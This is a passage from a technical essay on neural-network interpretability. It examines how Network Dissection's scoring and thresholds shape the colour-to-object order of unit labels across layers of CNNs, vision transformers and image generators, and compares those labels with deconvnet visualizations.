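Each unit keeps only its best-scoring label, so the ceiling on the score can turn a colour unit into an object unit. For example, suppose a unit is active on 50,000 pixels, all of them red, in a set of 10 million. If red covers 909,000 pixels, the unit's score for "red" is 50,000 / 909,000 = 0.055, the highest it could get for that label. Suppose also that buses cover 60,000 pixels and that 8,000 of the unit's active pixels lie on buses. Its score for "bus" is then 8,000 / 102,000 = 0.078. The unit counts as a bus detector, although it responds only to red and 84% of its active pixels are not on buses.

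The conv1 unit that people called "blue" and dissection labeled "sky" may be a real case of this. A different score would not necessarily be fairer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) considers a score that counts only how much of the mask a concept covers. This favors large concepts, even if the unit is active on a tiny fraction of their area. In the bus example, "red" would score higher, 100% to 16%.

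Objects also have more chances to get the highest score, because Broden has 584 of them and only 11 colours. Suppose every concept had a 0.1% chance of reaching a certain score by accident, independently of the others. At least one colour would then reach it for about 1% of units, and at least one object for 44%. Real scores are not independent, and many objects are too rare to overlap much with any mask, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. This advantage should matter most for units with no strong match, such as the curve detectors in the middle layers.

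The size of the vocabulary cannot by itself explain why objects are rare in the first layer and common in the last, because the same 584 object labels are available at conv1, where almost no units receive one. Colour labels are the most common at conv1 even though the scoring rule works against them. At conv5, the rule favours the reported result, since a unit that responds to brown things in general and to horses in particular will probably count as a horse unit.

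Texture labels are different because they cover whole images. The score for a texture uses only the images that have texture labels, which make up at most about a ninth of Broden. If the 47 textures are about equally common in these images, each covers roughly 2% of their pixels. A unit that is active on 0.5% of those pixels can then score at most about 0.23, and it reaches 0.04 if 20% of its mask overlaps the texture. This makes 0.04 much easier to reach for a texture than for an average colour.

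Position within the image doesn't matter for a texture label either. To match "dog", a unit has to be active on the dog, but to match "striped", it can be active anywhere in a photograph of stripes. This probably helps early units most. A unit that responds to short edges at one angle may be active all over such a photograph, which raises its score, and its responses to edges in ordinary street scenes don't lower it. Some of the texture units in the early layers may therefore be edge detectors. The low acceptance rate for texture labels at conv1 fits this explanation, although it comes from only 19 units.

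### Changing the thresholds

Bau and colleagues write that their qualitative results are "insensitive to the IoU threshold", because a different cutoff changes the number of detectors in all the networks but "relative orderings remain stable". This answers the worry that one network looks more interpretable than another only because the cutoff is 0.04. The mix of concept types could still change with the cutoff, and the ceiling suggests that it would. With a cutoff of 0.1, no colour that covers more than 5% of the pixels could have a detector, however well a unit matched it. The layer counts probably do not use the cutoff at all, so the claim about stable orderings has little bearing on them.

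The other threshold, which limits each mask to the strongest 0.5% of responses, matters more. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for the conv5 units of the Places copy. With looser thresholds, more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit selective for paintings at 0.5% and another selective for horses both had "brown" as their best match at looser settings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold is needed to reveal what is specific about a unit.

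Part of this change is arithmetic. At 4%, the highest possible score for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, while the highest possible score for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels falls from 1 to 0.125, because the mask is eight times as large as the object. The rest presumably reflects a real difference between a unit's strong and weak responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also found that lowering the threshold makes some types of label more common and others less so. They argue that the strongest responses give only a partial view of a unit, and in preliminary experiments they found that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions.

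The finding that most interpretable conv5 units are object units therefore applies to their strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues report the effect of a looser threshold only for conv5, so their test does not show how the contrast between layers would change. If conv1 units still mostly detected colour and texture at a threshold of 4%, conv1 and conv5 would look more alike than at 0.5%.

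## Which networks show the same order, and what produces it

The AlexNet counts come from one trained network, so some details could be accidents of training. Bau and colleagues checked this for conv5, the last convolutional layer, by training AlexNet on Places205 three more times from different random weights. The new networks had nearly the same accuracy as the original and similar numbers of conv5 detectors. Other studies have since labelled units in deeper convolutional networks, transformers and image generators, using vocabularies and scores that differ from the original ones.

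### Deeper convolutional networks

Along with the AlexNet counts, Zhou and colleagues published a comparison of layers in four networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. All four had more object and scene detectors in their later layers. The comparison includes every convolutional layer of AlexNet, but only selected layers of the other three networks, which are much deeper. The results for those three show the direction of the change, but not the exact layer where objects overtake textures, and they could miss a peak between two tested layers.

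The comparison also uses the number of unique detectors and their share of the layer's units. The share puts wide layers at a disadvantage. For example, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so unique detectors could make up at most 58% of the units.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Most object detectors appeared in the last few layers. The table gives the number of different concepts that units matched in conv5_1, the eleventh layer, and conv5_3, the last.

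| Concept type | Concepts in the vocabulary | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 335 | 28 | 51 |
| Part | 1,452 | 25 | 22 |
| Material | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Colour | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,823 | 70 | 93 |

The number of objects nearly doubles within two layers. Both layers have 512 units and maps of 14 × 14 positions, so neither width nor resolution explains the increase.

The other rows are harder to interpret. This vocabulary has no textures, so the study cannot test whether object units replace texture units in later layers. The part classes include the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as well as named parts. If the researchers split all 335 objects this way, 1,340 of the 1,452 part classes are halves. A unit that responds to the top of a wardrobe would then count as a part unit, so the slightly higher number of parts at conv5_1 is weak evidence that networks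 detect parts before whole objects. Objects already outnumber parts at conv5_1, although the vocabulary has more than four times as many part classes as object classes.

The colour row could hardly have shown a decline, because it counts distinct colours rather than units. The masks are also larger than in the original method, covering the strongest 1% of responses instead of 0.5%. This doubles the highest possible score for an average colour to about 0.11, and a unit now reaches 0.04 when 39% of its mask lies on the colour, rather than 74%.

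The pixel labels in this study come from a segmentation model, a network that assigns concepts to an image's pixels. It can label images that no person has annotated, including artificial ones, but it makes many mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

A different kind of labelling gives a similar result for ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels units using a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP represents images and texts as points in the same space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". The paper's method, SemanticLens, takes the images that activate a unit most strongly, crops each to the region that matters for the unit, and averages their positions in this space. The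 nearest text becomes the unit's label, unless it is hardly closer than an empty text, in which case the unit gets no label.

Early layers of ResNet50v2 had a larger share of colour and texture labels, while later layers had a larger share of animal and object labels. In the last layer, 146 of the 2,048 units had the label "dog", compared with 34 for "insect", 32 for "food" and 31 for "bird". The vocabulary lists "edge" and "corner" under object parts, together with "handle" and "lid", so a correctly labelled edge detector would count as a part unit.

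Dreyer and colleagues also found that the mix of concepts in the last layer varies even among networks with similar designs and the same training images. ResNet50v2, which had more extensive training than the ordinary ResNet50, had relatively more animal units and fewer animal-part units. VGG-16 had relatively more units for high-level concepts than the shallower VGG-13.

### Vision transformers

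In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet50 and four vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and passes them through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention lets every tile take in information from every other tile, so even the first block can combine information from opposite corners of the image.

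The study used CLIP-Dissect, which runs a large set of images through the network and finds the ones that activate each unit most. CLIP then scores how well each word in a list fits each image. CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with the word that best fits the unit's top images, relative to how well that word fits images in general.

The image set combined 50,000 ImageNet photographs with Broden's 63,305 images, and the word list held the 20,000 most common English words. Only 1,450 of these words became labels. The researchers sorted them into categories with the help of two chatbots and corrected the result by hand. The labels included 45 words for colours, 74 for textures and materials, and 449 for objects and machines, but parts had no separate category.

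All four transformers have 12 blocks, and the study labelled 768 units in each block. They differ in how they learned:

- The supervised transformer learned from ImageNet class labels.
- CLIP learned to match images with captions.
- DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without human labels.
- MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept a unit's label only if its similarity score was above the average for its layer. These thresholds averaged 0.17 for the supervised transformer, CLIP and MAE, and 0.21 for DINOv2 and ResNet50. In the transformers, between 309 and 331 units per layer kept their labels, depending on the model. In ResNet50, whose later layers are wider, the number rose from 32 in the first tested layer to 893 in the last.

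This kind of threshold keeps about 40% of a transformer's units in every layer, even if all the labels in a layer are poor, so it hides any difference in how easy the layers are to label. That difference was large in AlexNet. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that the category results stay the same with a fixed threshold.

In all four transformers, colour is the main category in the first layer and has almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, and objects and natural things, such as animals and plants, dominate the late layers. ResNet50 follows the same sequence but has more texture units in its middle layers than the transformers do. Labels also become more varied in later layers. The first layer of the supervised transformer has 19 units labelled "green", whereas in late layers most labels appear only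 once or twice.

The models differ in detail. Almost half of MAE's labelled units in the middle layers have labels for textures and materials, and about a quarter of CLIP's late units have labels for activities, such as golf or cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP has these activity units because the captions it was trained on often describe activities.

The early labels are the least reliable. Dreyer and colleagues tested both CLIP-based methods on ResNet50v2. They generated 40 images of each concept with an image generator and measured how strongly the units responded. A unit's label scores 1 if its images activate the unit more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. The table gives the average score for 200 units in each of the network's four blocks, with labels from Broden.

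| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| SemanticLens | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Both methods do far better than chance in the last block, but their labels are hardly better than random ones in the first two. Dreyer and colleagues think this is because the available words suit these early units poorly, so no label's pictures stand out. CLIP-Dissect did better in the second block with ImageNet's class names (0.62, against 0.51 for random labels), so the result depends on the word list. A wrong label could still fall in the right broad category, for example if a unit for green is labelled "blue". Even so, the finding that early units respond to colours and textures rests on weaker labels than the finding that late units respond to objects.

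Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, avoided this problem by comparing whole layers instead of labelling units. They studied four models: DINOv2, ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional classifier), iGPT (a transformer trained to predict an image's next pixel) and a supervised transformer. For each image, they found the ten images with the most similar activations in a given layer and checked what these neighbours had in common.

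The first check used three simple properties: how many edges an image has, how warm its colours are and how rough its texture is. For each property, Mahaut and Baroni formed groups of 100 images with low, middling and high values. If a layer arranged images at random, 15.2% of an image's neighbours would share a group with it. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% did. This result supports the early half of the layer order without relying on words, and the check covers edges, which Broden lacks.

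The second check used photographs that several people had named. In every model except iGPT, neighbours shared more of these names in later layers. In ConvNeXt, however, a simple classifier could recognise some kinds of object well from one layer and poorly from the next, and different objects were easiest to recognise at different layers.

Agreement between this method and dissection is informative because a layer can hold the same information with or without interpretable units. Bau and colleagues showed this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with random mixtures of them. The mixtures kept all the information, so a suitably adjusted network could classify images exactly as before, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

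### Receptive fields

The most obvious explanation of the order is that receptive fields grow with depth, since a unit cannot respond to a whole object that is much larger than its field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues tested how much of its theoretical field each AlexNet unit actually uses. They took the images that activated the unit most strongly and covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with random values, moving the patch in steps of three pixels to make about 5,000 altered copies of each image. If covering a region changed the response a lot, the unit was using that region. They then aligned the results from different images and averaged them.

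| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, Places copy | Measured, ImageNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

Units at pool1 use almost the whole theoretical field, but units at pool5 use a region only 72 pixels wide, little more than a third of the theoretical 195. A square of that size covers 10% of AlexNet's input image, whereas the theoretical field covers 74%. The average widths are almost identical in the two copies of AlexNet despite their different training images, although individual pool5 units vary widely, with a spread of about 20 pixels around the average.

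Field size explains well why the first layer lacks object units, but it explains the later layers less completely. The measured field width grows only from 52 to 72 pixels between conv3 and pool5. This nearly doubles the area, so larger fields may contribute to the rising share of object units, but even in pool5 a typical unit uses only a small part of the image.

Larger fields also cannot explain why colour units become rare. A unit may need a wide field to detect a bus, but a wide field does not prevent it from responding to red. If field size were the only influence, late layers could have as many colour units as early ones, with object units added.

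Convolutional networks are poorly suited to testing this explanation further, because their receptive fields grow with depth. In VGG-16, the formula for plain stacks gives a receptive field 132 pixels wide at conv5_1 and 196 at conv5_3. The sharp increase in object concepts between these layers could come from the wider fields, the two extra layers of computation, or both.

### Successive nonlinear steps

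Transformers are better for separating the effect of limited receptive fields from that of depth, because their first block can already draw on the whole image. Their early blocks still contain colour units, so Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that limited receptive fields are not the only cause of the order. They suggest that complex concepts may need the nonlinear steps that come with depth.

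A nonlinear step does more than add up weighted inputs, such as replacing negative totals with zero. One such step may not be enough to detect a shape whether it is lighter or darker than its background. Suppose a unit's weights add up to zero, and its total is 10 for a pale shape on a dark background. If light and dark swap places, the total becomes −10, and the network replaces it with zero. The unit can therefore respond to a white dog on dark grass but not to a black dog on snow. A second unit with the opposite weights responds to the black dog, and a unit in the next layer can add the two outputs to respond to either dog.

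Images of dogs vary in pose, size and position as well as contrast, and other objects may hide part of the dog. A unit that responds to most dogs and few other things therefore probably needs several such steps, whereas a weighted sum of three colour channels is enough to separate red patches from green ones. This argument requires only that the computation take more than one step, so the units in between need not stand for paws or ears.

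A transformer's first block can combine distant tiles, but Dorszewski and colleagues did not measure how much it does so. Units in AlexNet use far less of the image than the architecture allows, and the same could be true of early transformer units. If those units respond mostly to their own tile, small receptive fields could still explain the order.

Comparing AlexNet with VGG-16 suggests that the number of steps is not sufficient either. In AlexNet, object units are already the largest group of interpretable units at the third convolutional layer, while in VGG-16 most object units are in the last few of its 13 layers. VGG-16 has small filters, so its receptive field at the third convolutional layer is only 10 pixels wide, against 99 in AlexNet, and does not exceed 90 pixels until the tenth layer. Object units in convolutional networks probably need both enough steps and a large enough field.

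Mahaut and Baroni found that layers at the same relative depth in different models usually resemble each other most, so a layer halfway through one network is most similar to a layer about halfway through another. The change tends to stretch over the whole network, which suggests that training plays a part as well as any fixed minimum number of steps. If only that minimum mattered, a very deep network could have object units after a few layers and keep them from then on.

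Zhou and colleagues also argue for depth on the grounds that deeper networks tend to have more unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking is weak evidence because the networks also differ in width, and VGG has the most unique detectors as a share of its units. When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 units to 768 and replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler stage, the number of unique detectors rose considerably, although the network had no additional convolutional layers and about the same accuracy.

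### The training task

Bau and colleagues proposed that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. They found that AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors in conv5. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, as expected when the input contains no colour.

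These networks have essentially the same architecture as the AlexNets trained on ImageNet and Places. Their conv5 units have similar theoretical receptive fields and sit at the same depth, yet they respond to a different mix of concepts. Field size and depth therefore don't guarantee that objects will be the most common concept in the last convolutional layer. They make object units possible, and the task influences how many the network develops.

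But object units can form without human labels. *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017) examined a network trained to predict the background sound that goes with a picture. In its top convolutional layer, 91 of the 256 units were selective for objects, compared with 117 in a network trained on Places. Recognising people or cars probably helps with predicting sound, so this fits the same hypothesis.

Further training on a new task can also change what units detect. When Zhou and colleagues took the ImageNet AlexNet and continued its training on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. All three still detected objects or scenes.

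Training on a more unusual task can change the mix of concept types. Dorszewski and colleagues further trained three of their transformers and the ResNet50 to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight classes. Colour and shape are the main clues to a cell's class. In the transformers, on average, units for colours and textures became more common, while units for natural things, objects and activities became rarer. The models still classified at least 98% of the test images correctly, so a network can evidently do very well with fewer object units if the task depends on appearance.

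The task cannot fully explain the order, because the four transformers in the original comparison learned from class labels, captions, unlabelled images and images with hidden parts, yet all of them detect colours in their first layers and objects or natural things in their last. The training procedure also matters when the task stays the same. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet on Places205 without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 50.0% with dropout, but conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

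Dissecting every layer of an untrained network would be the clearest way to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. If its early units already matched colours and its late units matched objects, learning would contribute little to the order. Zhou and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but they compare layers only in trained networks.

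In snapshots of the Places205 AlexNet taken during training, object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 steps. At 256 images per step, the network had by then processed about 2.6 million images, slightly more than one pass through the training set. This suggests that the architecture alone does not produce many object units in conv5.

The snapshots also suggest that not every unit starts with simple concepts and moves on to complex ones. Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units detected textures or materials before they detected objects or parts. Some units did change concept, and Zhou and colleagues describe two that detected roads before cars and aeroplanes. But roads count as objects in Broden, so these units changed from one object to another. The order of concepts across layers therefore does not simply reflect the order in which individual units learn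 them.

### Networks that produce images

An image generator reverses the usual direction of computation, starting from a list of random numbers and ending with pixels. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generated images from photographs, and the generator learns to make this difficult. Because there is no input image in which its units could detect objects, researchers can instead check whether a unit is active where a certain object later appears in the output.

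In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared units across layers of a generator of living-room images with 14 internal convolutional layers. In the first layer, almost no units matched objects, except for two that tended to be active near the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

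The labels for layer 4, in the middle of this generator, are fairly reliable. For 201 of the layer's 512 units, at least half of the people who described the unit chose the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of them (97%). This check covered only one layer, so it does not show whether the labels for the first and last layers are equally good.

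In the 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested the layers of a generator of kitchen images with the same vocabulary as for VGG-16. The number of different objects and parts they found peaked in a similar place, at layer 5, which had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. The part units again include some that match half of an object.

How much of the image a unit can affect doesn't seem to be enough to explain what the first layer of a generator represents. In the kitchen generator, each position in the earliest 4 × 4 maps corresponds to 64 × 64 pixels of the output, while each position in the 16 × 16 maps at layer 5 corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. The earliest units can therefore affect the largest areas, but few of them match an object if the living-room generator is typical. It seems to take several steps to turn random numbers into something that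 corresponds to a table, just as it does to recognise a table from pixels.

The generator's last layers suggest that a layer's closeness to the pixels matters more than its position in the sequence. A classifier's colour and texture units are concentrated near its input, the only place where it has pixels. In a generator, the pixels are only at the output, where the network must set the exact colour of every point.

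If this is right, a network with pixels at both ends should be most object-like in the middle. The iGPT model comes close to this case, since it receives pixels and predicts the next one. In Mahaut and Baroni's tests, the images that iGPT treated as similar shared the most names in its middle layers and fewer in its late ones. But even at its peak, this agreement with human names was low, and all of iGPT's layers arranged images in much the same way. iGPT therefore supports the idea less strongly than the generators do.

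## Comparison with deconvolution visualizations

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), published four years before Network Dissection, includes pictures that seem to show much the same order. Zeiler and Fergus made the pictures with a deconvnet, which starts from one activation and runs the network's operations approximately in reverse until it reaches pixels. The pictures are a useful check on the dissection counts because they involve neither Broden nor IoU.

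### How a deconvnet works

A deconvnet needs no training, because it borrows the filters of the network it examines. First the network processes a photograph in the ordinary way, and a program records where the largest value lies in every max-pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these recorded positions switches. The program then picks one activation, which is the value of one unit at one position, and sets all the others in that layer to zero. From there it works down through the layers in three steps:

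1. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was and fills the rest of the window with zeros. Layers without pooling skip this step.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's filters in transposed form, which turns the values into values for the layer below.

The program repeats these steps until it arrives at three colour channels, which it can display as a picture.

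Suppose a map has 4 × 4 values and the network pools it in four separate 2 × 2 windows. (AlexNet's windows are larger and overlap, but the principle is the same.) The first column of the table shows the map on the way up. The maxima are 3 and 5 in the upper windows and 4 and 6 in the lower ones. The switches record only the positions of these maxima. On the way down, the signals 2 and −1 arrive for the upper windows and 0 and 3 for the lower ones.

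| Map on the way up | Signal after unpooling | Signal after rectification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 3 0 2 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 0 2 5 1 | 0 0 −1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 2 0 6 | 0 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 3 |

The positions of the 2 and the 3 depend on the photograph. If the maxima had been in other corners of their windows, the same four signals would have produced a different picture.

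An ordinary filter turns the values in its window into one number. The transposed filter used in the filtering step spreads one number over the window in proportion to the same weights. With a single row of weights −1, 0 and 1, a value of 2 becomes −2, 0 and 2, which looks like a border between dark and light. Where the windows overlap, the results add up.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that this procedure is almost the same as backpropagation, the calculation that tells a training program how a small change in each value would affect the output. The unpooling and filtering steps are identical, and only rectification differs. Let X be a unit's total on the way up and R the signal that reaches it on the way down. The signal that continues downwards is

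- R if R > 0, and otherwise 0, in a deconvnet
- R if X > 0, and otherwise 0, in backpropagation

A deconvnet picture is only an approximate record of what produced the activation. For example, a unit whose total was −4 outputs zero and contributes nothing to the activation, but the deconvnet still passes on a signal of 3 that reaches it. The deconvnet also drops a signal of −3 that reaches an active unit, even though this signal means that the unit held the activation down.

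### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus visualized a modified AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In the original AlexNet, they found that the first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that its large steps caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the width of the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2, which also made the network more accurate.

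For layers 2 to 5, they took a random subset of units and showed each unit's nine strongest activations in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. Every deconvnet picture appears next to the patch of the photograph it came from. Their descriptions are brief:

- Layer 2 responds to corners and other combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 captures textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text.
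- Layer 4 varies more and is more specific to particular classes, with units for dog faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 shows whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many units fell into each type. Choosing units at random partly guards against showing only the most attractive ones, but the units they mention specifically may not be typical. "Layer 3 captures textures" could mean that most of the displayed units looked like textures, or only that the textures stood out.

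### The two accounts layer by layer

| Layer | Zeiler and Fergus (ImageNet) | Two largest groups in Zhou and colleagues (Places205) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No description by concept | Colour, texture |
| 2 | Corners, combinations of edges and colours | Texture, colour |
| 3 | Textures, text | Object, texture |
| 4 | Dog faces, birds' legs | Object, texture |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses | Object, texture |

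The accounts agree that the early layers respond to simple patterns, that colour matters in those layers, and that the last layer responds mostly to objects. In layer 2, they disagree most clearly about edges and corners, which dissection could not have found because Broden has no labels for them. Both accounts could be right about the same unit. If a unit responds to a border between orange and blue, a person may describe it as an edge with colours, while dissection may label it "orange".

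The layer in which edge detectors appear also depends on the network. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet classifier without pooling layers. Its first layer lacked the usual Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. These filters appeared only in the third layer.

The accounts also differ on when objects first appear. In the dissection counts, objects are already the largest group at conv3, whereas Zeiler and Fergus describe textures in layer 3 and whole objects only in layer 5. Much of this difference probably comes from how "object" is defined. Broden's object category includes grass, sky and road, although they have no fixed shape and a person might recognise them in a small patch mainly by texture or colour. A layer 3 unit that responds to grass could therefore be an object unit in the dissection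 counts and a texture unit in Zeiler and Fergus's description.

Smaller receptive fields may contribute too. If the modified network keeps AlexNet's 5 × 5 filters in the second layer, the formula for plain stacks gives the following widths:

| Receptive field (pixels) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 | 51 | 99 | 131 | 163 |
| Modified network | 7 | 27 | 75 | 107 | 139 |

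A layer 3 unit in the modified network takes input from an image area only 57% as large as in AlexNet, so it has less room for a whole object.

The different training images are a third possible reason, and they best explain the difference in parts. Both layer 4 examples are body parts, while parts make up only 7% of the interpretable units at conv4 in the dissection counts. Those counts describe a network trained on scenes. In the network trained on ImageNet, the crowd workers of 2014 found that part units peaked around conv4, which fits the layer 4 pictures well. Some of the difference could still come from the labels, since Broden has one "leg" label for all animals and a unit for birds' legs might overlap better with "bird".

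The accounts also give different but compatible timings for training. Zeiler and Fergus found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. In the dissection snapshots, object detectors began to appear in conv5 after about one pass. Both can be true because a unit can reach an IoU of 0.04 long before training stops changing which image activates it most strongly.

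### The grass unit

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that one layer 5 unit responds to grass, so the description "whole objects" does not fit it. The nine patches that activate it most seem to have little in common because their foreground objects differ, but the deconvnet pictures leave out these objects and show the grass behind them.

If the unit does respond to grass, a person looking only at photographs could miss it. Dissection would probably also label it a grass unit, because Broden has pixel labels for grass and the unit's mask should overlap with them whatever is in the foreground. But dissection would then count the unit as an object detector, although it responds to what most people would call the background.

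### Sorting units by their pictures

Sorting deconvnet pictures can also provide counts. In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) used an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers to predict activity in the human visual cortex. They drew deconvnet pictures to see what the classifier's layers represent. The pictures for the low layers resembled Gabor filters and textures, and those for the high layers resembled object parts and objects.

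They later had a volunteer who did not know the purpose of the study sort all 1,888 convolutional units into nine classes. For each unit, the volunteer saw four deconvnet pictures together with the photographs they came from. The researchers grouped the classes into three levels:

| Level | Classes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Blob, contrast, edge | 99% of layer 1 |
| Middle | Contour, shape, texture | More than 57% of the intermediate layers |
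| High | Irregular pattern, object part, entire object | 55% of layer 5 |

This count of every unit supports the general order. Zeiler and Fergus did not provide such a count. But one person judged all the units in five one-hour sessions, spending less than ten seconds per unit. The 55% at layer 5 also includes irregular patterns, so the share of objects and parts may be lower.

The nine classes include edges but not colours, whereas Broden includes colours but not edges. A first-layer unit that responds to red therefore had to count as a blob or a contrast here. Both counts show that first-layer units respond to something simple, but neither can show whether colours or edges are more common there.

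For the later layers, the two counts are compatible when both are expressed as shares of all units. The volunteer sorted every unit, while dissection left out many that were not interpretable. In the dissection counts, parts, objects and scenes make up 61% of the interpretable units at conv4 but 41% of all units there. Their share of all units is 36% at conv3 and 59% at conv5. The volunteer placed fewer than 43% of the units in the intermediate layers at the high level, and 55% of those in the last layer. The categories do not match exactly, so the close agreement at the last layer may be partly luck.

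Güçlü and van Gerven also measured complexity without using human categories, by compressing the deconvnet pictures and comparing file sizes. File size increased with depth. However, later layers have larger receptive fields, and a larger piece of a photograph usually contains more detail, so the increase could come from receptive field size as well as from what the units have learned.

### How independent the agreement is

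Dissection and deconvnet pictures both start from a unit's strongest responses, so neither shows much about its weak ones. The deconvnet pictures are far more selective. If a layer 5 map has 13 × 13 positions, as in AlexNet, the nine activations shown for each unit are about one in a million of its responses to 50,000 photographs, while dissection keeps one in 200. Zhou and colleagues found that less selective thresholds made colour and texture labels more common at conv5. Stricter selection should therefore favour objects, so it cannot explain why objects appeared in later layers in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures than in dissection.

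The two accounts also share some expectations. Bau and colleagues cite Zeiler and Fergus, chose Broden's concepts to range from "low-level concepts such as colors" to "higher-level concepts such as objects", and introduce the layer order with the words "confirming intuition". Because a program calculated how well each unit matched a label, these expectations could only affect which labels were available.

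A more serious problem is that a deconvnet visualization may depend mostly on the input image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that a deconvnet with max-pooling partly reconstructs that image, regardless of which output class it is supposed to explain.

The proofs concern a small network with one convolutional layer, followed by rectification and an output layer. Its weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Since the network is untrained, one would expect a picture of its features to be noise.

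Their first theorem is about guided backpropagation, a variant of the deconvnet that Springenberg and colleagues introduced. It blocks a signal if the unit was inactive on the way up or if the signal is negative on the way down. With enough random filters, the result is approximately the input image. A patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0 shows why. Take four filters:

| Filter weights | Response to the patch (1, 0) | Active? |
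|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | No |
| (−2, −2) | −2 | No |

The average of the two active filters is (1.5, 0), a brighter copy of the patch, while the average of all four is (0, 0). Even when filters are random, the average of those that respond to a patch resembles the patch.

Guided backpropagation adds up only the active filters and multiplies each by its weight in the output layer, with negative weights set to zero. For a patch *y*, *N* random filters and weights with a standard deviation of *c*, the sum is approximately

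N × (c / √(2π)) × (c / √(2π)) × y / |y|

The first bracket is the average output weight after negative weights are set to zero, and the second is how strongly, on average, the active filters point in the direction of the patch. The last factor is the patch, scaled to a length of one. Because the formula uses only the average of the output weights, the picture is about the same for every class. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

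The second theorem covers a deconvnet without max-pooling, which produces random noise. A deconvnet ignores which units were active, so it adds up the filters of active and inactive units, and they cancel out as in the example. With max-pooling, it mostly selects active units, because the switches point to the largest response in each window, which is usually positive. The deconvnet then behaves approximately like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues note that the match can never be exact, since a window may contain no positive response or several.

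Their experiments match the theory. In a network with 256 filters and random weights, the deconvnet picture for a photograph of a cat was noise, but the cat became recognisable once they added a max-pooling layer. In VGG-16 with random weights, the picture reproduced even fine details. A recognisable deconvnet picture is therefore not evidence by itself that a network has learned anything.

The theorems do not apply directly to trained networks. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the copy is only partial. Nie and colleagues argue that this partial copy is still the same for every class, because the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar weights. They illustrate this with histograms for two units, which is weak support because two units can have the same range of weights arranged completely differently.

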